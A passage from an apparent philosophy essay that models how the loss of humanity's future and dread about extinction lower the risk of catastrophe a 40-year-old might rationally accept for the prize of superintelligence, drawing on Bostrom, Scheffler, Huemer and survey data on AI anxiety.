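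So far, expecting that humanity may end does not seem to disrupt most people's lives. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. In an October 2025 survey cited by SmarterArticles, 53% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

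These findings don't settle whether the prospect of extinction would demoralize people, as Scheffler predicts, because respondents may not believe their own answers firmly enough for the belief to affect them. If a person tells a pollster that extinction is likely and then renews her 30-year mortgage, we learn little from her mood about how she would feel if she were sure. Even someone who sincerely puts the risk at 10% is still 90% confident that humanity will continue, and Scheffler's prediction is about people who have lost that confidence.

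The closest evidence on how expecting extinction relates to well-being is a survey of 3,270 people in Germany about anxiety over AI. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports that people with more of this anxiety had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and of general anxiety (0.34). They were also slightly less satisfied with their lives (−0.16) and had a slightly weaker sense that their lives were worth living (−0.21). Anxiety over AI would account for less than 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

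The questionnaire was about AI in general, not extinction, so a translator who fears for her job could score as high as someone who fears for the species. Generally anxious people are also likely to be anxious about AI. The journalist Theara Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are taking their worries about AI to therapists, but this too includes worries of every kind. None of these figures relates expecting extinction to how much a person saves, whether she keeps studying or whether she has children.

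People who think the world will end in their lifetimes provide better evidence about conviction. About a third of Americans think so, according to *End of world beliefs are common*, which presents six pilot studies and a main survey of 1,409 people from six religious and nonreligious groups. Matthew Billet, who led the research, expected responses to vary rather than be uniformly apathetic or alarmed. He separated beliefs about how soon the end will come from beliefs about who will cause it and whether it will be good. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end was near supported more extreme action against global threats. Those who thought God controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

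This counts against a simple prediction of apathy. But the believers include people who expect something better to follow, and Billet told DW that someone who expects a utopia afterwards, and expects to help bring it about, can tolerate threats that distress others. In Scheffler's asteroid scenario, nothing better follows. People can also support drastic action after losing interest in their careers.

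People who work on AI know more about the danger than most survey respondents, and some of them are afraid. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened". SmarterArticles adds that, by his account, some colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property. They were planning to survive, so this sounds like fear for themselves and their families. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, yet he continues to work on preventing it. Unlike the cancer researcher's work, his becomes more important as the danger grows. These are a few remarks from people with strong views, and others who were overwhelmed by fear may have left the field without telling a reporter.

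### What the waiting costs

Quality-adjusted years make it possible to compare dread with the other stakes in an extinction gamble. If dread makes each year 5% less good, ten such years cost

$$0.05 \times 10 = 0.5 \text{ years},$$

or six months of good life. Forty years of the same dread would cost two years.

The Finnish study gives a rough check on the 5%. The rate of mental disorder was about 18 percentage points higher among frequent worriers than among people who never worried. If fear caused the whole difference and a common mental disorder makes life a fifth worse, the average frequent worrier loses 0.18 × 0.2, or about 3.6% of the value of each year. That comes to a little over four months in ten years. Both assumptions are guesses, and the first probably overstates the effect of fear. The loss would be smaller for the majority who worried less often. A person disabled by fear could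 lose far more than 5%, as some people with depression do.

Another way to estimate the harm is to start with the effect of being certain that humanity will end. If certainty would make the 40-year-old's remaining years a quarter less enjoyable, and dread rises in proportion to the probability of the end, a 10% risk would make them 2.5% less enjoyable. Over a decade, that is equivalent to losing three months. But dread may not rise in proportion, since most people seem to ignore a risk of that size while a few can think of nothing else.

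Dread harms her whether or not the catastrophe happens. If the risk of extinction is 10%, losing half a year for certain is as bad for her as losing five years only if everyone dies. Dread can therefore be worse for her than a larger loss that is unlikely to occur.

Still, half a year is small compared with the gains in Bostrom's calculations. If a firm ban on superintelligence would spare her the dread, her acceptable risk for 1,400 years would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points, and her acceptable risk for 20 extra years would fall from 33% to 32.5%. If other countries would go on developing AI anyway, refusing would not spare her the dread, so she should leave the dread out of the comparison.

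Dread is also a weak reason to launch sooner. If it makes her life 5% worse, she loses the equivalent of about two and a half weeks of good life by waiting another year. But if waiting that year cut the extinction risk from 20% to 18%, and a successful launch would give her 1,400 years, she would gain 28 expected years.

Only part of the half-year belongs in her extinction penalty $E$, because anyone would also be frightened to learn that she had a 10% chance of dying within ten years while humanity survived. The German figures for conventional and nuclear war suggest that much of the fear is for one's own life. If four-fifths of her dread were for her own life, the prospect of humanity ending would add about five weeks to what she loses over the decade.

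## How far the loss of humanity's future lowers the risk worth taking

The extinction penalty $E$ is a number of years, so it can go straight into the comparison behind Bostrom's 97% threshold. Let $L_0$ be the years the 40-year-old can expect if nobody launches superintelligence, $L_1$ the years she can expect if a launch succeeds, and $x$ the probability that the launch kills everyone. If it does, she gets no more years and loses $E$ as well, so failure counts as $-E$ instead of zero. Launching is better for her if

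$$(1-x)L_1 - xE > L_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < \frac{L_1-L_0}{L_1+E}.$$

With $L_0$ at 40, her acceptable risk is:

| Extinction penalty $E$ | Success gives her 1,400 years | Success gives her 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 40 years | 94% | 20% |
| 80 years | 92% | 14% |
| 1,360 years | 49% | 1.4% |

How much $E$ lowers the acceptable risk depends on its size relative to $L_1$. A penalty as large as $L_1$ halves the acceptable risk, and a much smaller one hardly changes it. A penalty of forty years is two-thirds of a 60-year loss but only about 3% of a 1,400-year loss, so it makes little difference to someone who would already lose the chance of 1,400 years.

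Rearranging the formula gives the penalty that would make her refuse a particular risk, which is $(L_1-L_0)/x - L_1$. To turn down a 10% risk of extinction, she would need a penalty of 12,200 years if success gave her 1,400 years, but only 140 if it gave her 60. If success gave her 60 years, a penalty of 20 years would be enough to make her turn down a 25% risk.

Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for the prospect of living to 1,000. If the extinction penalty alone explained this reluctance, $E$ would have to be about 91,000 years for a 40-year-old. It is hard to believe that anything could be worth that much to one person, so most of the reluctance must have other causes.

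The penalty also gives her a reason to wait for safer systems. This reason doesn't weaken as she ages, because extinction could still defeat her projects after her death. Suppose the risk is 20% now and shrinks by 10% a year, and success would give her 1,400 years. At Bostrom's average death rate, she should wait about eight months if $E$ is zero, eleven months if it is 40 years, and seven years if it is 1,360 years.

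### What Scheffler's comparison implies

Scheffler holds that, in some respects, the collective afterlife matters more to us than our own survival. If that meant losing humanity's future was worse for the 40-year-old than losing the rest of her life, $E$ would be more than 40 years. Her acceptable risk would then be below 94% for the large prize and below 20% for the small one, but that alone does not rule out taking the gamble.

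"Our own survival" could also include the much longer life on offer. Suppose dying at 80 with generations to follow would be as good for her as living 1,400 more years with humanity ending when she dies. Then $1400 - E = 40$, so $E$ is 1,360 years, and she should still accept a risk of up to 49%.

The lectures support neither reading. Scheffler compares how much people's enthusiasm for life depends on believing in their own survival with how much it depends on believing in humanity's. He does not compare how many years of good life they would lose from two events.

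Suppose that knowing she will die at 80 makes the 40-year-old's remaining years worse by the equivalent of one year, and that knowing humanity will end soon afterwards makes them worse by ten. The collective afterlife then matters far more to her, in Scheffler's sense, than her own survival past 80. But ten years is a quarter of the 40 she would lose by dying tonight, and she loses them only if she knows humanity will end.

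### A catastrophe that leaves nobody to be demoralized

In Scheffler's scenarios, people live on knowing that humanity will end. A launch that kills everyone overnight leaves nobody in that position. Someone who dies in the launch can't despair in years she doesn't live, so adding forty years of despair to the forty years of life she loses would count the same years twice.

Suppose instead that a failed launch made everyone infertile but killed nobody. If despair made each of her remaining years a quarter less good, she would still have the equivalent of 30 good years. Her acceptable risk would be 99% for the large prize and 67% for the small one, higher than if failure killed her. Even if despair made those years worthless, she would lose 40 years, the same as in a sudden death. Infertility would be worse for her than being killed only if it made her remaining life worse than nothing. A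 catastrophe that people saw coming a year ahead could cause both despair and early death, but the despair would last only that year. If the year were as bad for her as a good year is good, it would add two years to $E$, because she would lose a good year and live through an equally bad one.

In a sudden extinction, the penalty has to come from dread beforehand or from projects that fail because nobody is left to continue them. A project that others can continue gives its founder some protection against her own death, much as having children does in Growiec and Prettner's model. Extinction removes that protection. A half-written memoir adds nothing to $E$, because an ordinary death would also leave it unfinished.

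This suggests an upper limit on $E$. Dying already takes away the years she has not yet lived, so the loss of humanity's future can only make the years she *has* lived worth less. If the worst it can do is make them worthless, $E$ cannot exceed her age. It would reach 40 years only if every friendship and good meal of her life had been worth nothing because humanity ended tonight. Someone could argue for a higher limit by holding that a defeated project is bad for a person, and not just worthless, but would then have to explain why it is bad enough to outweigh everything else in her life.

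The limit is higher for her 85-year-old father. For 20 extra years, he could accept an 80% risk with no penalty, but only 18% if extinction would make his whole past worthless. This penalty is largest for old people because they have the most past to lose, even though they have the least future.

The table shows what different losses could add up to for the 40-year-old. The figure for dread comes from the earlier estimate of about five weeks over a decade. The other figures are only illustrations.

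| Loss | Theories of well-being that could count it | $E$ in years | Acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Acceptable risk for 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of dread about humanity's end | All of them | 0.1 | 97% | 33% |
| Half the value of 15 years spent on a vaccine | Success Theory and some list theories | 7.5 | 97% | 30% |
| All the value of a 20-year career | List theories on which achievements have to last | 20 | 96% | 25% |
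| All the value of her life so far | Theories on which nothing is good for her without a human future | 40 | 94% | 20% |

A hedonist can count only the dread, which is too small to matter here. On Parfit's Success Theory, $E$ could be almost nothing for a pianist and several years for a vaccine researcher. The last row is the hardest to defend, because Scheffler himself makes exceptions for friendship and relief from pain. A theory that counted every desire could give a larger figure, but such theories have trouble accounting for self-sacrifice.

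Some losses would occur even if nobody foresaw the end, but they wouldn't belong to any one person. *Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished, quite apart from the happiness that future people would miss. A physicist who spent her career on one part of an unfinished theory might count the failure of that part as her own loss. A woman who never studied physics could regret that nobody finished the theory, but that wouldn't make her own life worse.

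The penalty could be smaller if something carried on in humanity's place. Scheffler considers a new species of nonhuman persons that appears as humans die out. He thinks it might offer some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts that people would find its survival as good as humanity's. Machines that never fall ill would not console a vaccine researcher, but a mathematician whose theorems they went on using might lose very little.

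### If no number of years is enough

Some people would say the calculation is misguided because no number of extra years could make up for the end of humanity. Philosophers call this ranking lexical priority, after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. It amounts to making $E$ infinite in the formula, which reduces the acceptable risk to zero.

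Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that when outcomes are uncertain, such rankings may be irrelevant to real decisions, be absurdly demanding, or lead to paradoxes. The extinction gamble illustrates each problem. If the priority applies only when extinction is certain, it gives no guidance on a launch with a 20% risk. If it applies to every risk, the 40-year-old should give up all her remaining years to make extinction one in a trillion less likely. If she ignores risks below 1%, she should refuse one launch with a 5% risk but could accept ten at 0.9% each, which together carry a risk of 8.6%.

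Others think lexical priorities can survive these problems. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and defends the view that nobody should sacrifice a person's life for the trivial pleasures of others, however many would benefit. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses such priorities to express the precautionary principle in decision theory, with catastrophic climate change as an example.

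But these are views about morality and public policy. For $E$ to be infinite, humanity's end would have to be worse *for her* than losing any number of good years. Dying tonight to save humanity would then be infinitely good for her and no sacrifice. She can still refuse the gamble because she cares about humanity more than about her own life. On Parfit's present-aim theory, that could be entirely rational, but her reason would not be self-interest.

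### If the extra years are worth less

The loss of humanity's future matters more if a very long life is worth less than its length suggests. If the boredom Bernard Williams predicted set in after a few decades, the small-prize column of the first table might be more realistic even for someone who lived 1,400 years.

On Bostrom's mild curve for diminishing returns, the value of a life of $T$ years is proportional to $T^{0.74}$. Applied to 40 and 1,400 years without any other discount, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. Any plausible penalty for the loss of humanity's future would still make little difference.

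Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers her acceptable risk much more, to 44% with no penalty and to 20% with a penalty of 40 years. Without the discount, the same penalty lowers it by only three percentage points. Fading connections to her later self could have an effect similar to the discount's. Someone who finds both the discount and a large penalty plausible therefore has a much stronger case against the gamble than either gives on its own.

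Scheffler's view of mortality gives another reason to value the extra years less. *Reconstructing Scheffler's Afterlife* explains that he thinks death is essential to living a meaningful life in progressive stages. Someone who stayed as healthy as a 20-year-old for centuries might lose the sense of moving from youth to middle age to old age. If people who stopped ageing also stopped having children, she would live without the new generations that Scheffler thinks people need. Winning would then bring her some of the penalty too. If that were as bad for her as losing ten years, her acceptable risk for the small prize, with $E$ at 40, would fall from 20% to 11%. For the large prize, it would stay at 94%.

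The quality of the years also matters. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argued that life could stay meaningful even if AI did all the work and nobody lacked anything. Häggström suspects that most readers will react to the book's scenarios with something like "yuck". If life after a successful launch were only half as good as life now, 1,400 years would be worth 700, and with $E$ at 40 her acceptable risk would be 89%. The smaller prize would be worth 30 years, less than the 40 she already has, so she should refuse the launch even if it were perfectly safe.

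### The risk that remains after refusing

So far, we have assumed that humanity survives if it refuses to build superintelligence. But Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence would still face some risk of extinction, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. He thinks a superintelligence that shared our goals could reduce that risk, for example by countering new bioweapons or helping governments avoid war.

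Let $b$ be the probability that, if she refuses, humanity ends during her lifetime or soon enough afterwards to defeat her projects. Refusing is then worth $L_0 - bE$ to her. If a successful launch would remove the background risk, launching is better for her when

$$x < \frac{L_1-L_0+bE}{L_1+E}.$$

Here $L_0$ stays at 40, as it would if the danger came mostly after her death.

| Chance that humanity ends if she refuses | 60 years, $E$ = 0 | 60 years, $E$ = 40 | 60 years, $E$ = 80 | 1,400 years, $E$ = 1,360 |
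|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 49% |
| 10% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 33% | 40% | 43% | 74% |

In the bottom row, she accepts more risk for the small prize when the penalty is larger. If humanity probably has no future without superintelligence, a woman whose life's work depends on that future has more reason to gamble than one who doesn't care about it. As $E$ grows without limit, her acceptable risk approaches $b$. So even someone who thinks no number of years could make up for humanity's end should favour a launch if it makes that end less likely.

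A danger that could strike during her lifetime also lowers her life expectancy. Bostrom's figure of 40 years doesn't include new threats to humanity. A constant extinction risk of 0.5% a year would cut it to about 33 and give her a one-in-six chance of dying in the extinction. With $E$ at 40 years, her acceptable risk for the small prize would then rise from 20% to 33%.

These increases depend on superintelligence making the world safer. If humanity had the same 10% chance of ending after her death whether she refused or the launch succeeded, then with $E$ at 40 her acceptable risk for the small prize would be 21% instead of 24%.

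Refusing might also leave the launch to somebody else. If a rival would launch next year at a risk $y$, she would face the same two outcomes either way, so apart from the year's delay she should prefer whichever launch was less likely to kill everyone. The size of $E$ would affect how much she cared about the difference between $x$ and $y$, but not which launch she should prefer. $E$ could change her choice only if her refusal might also stop the rival.
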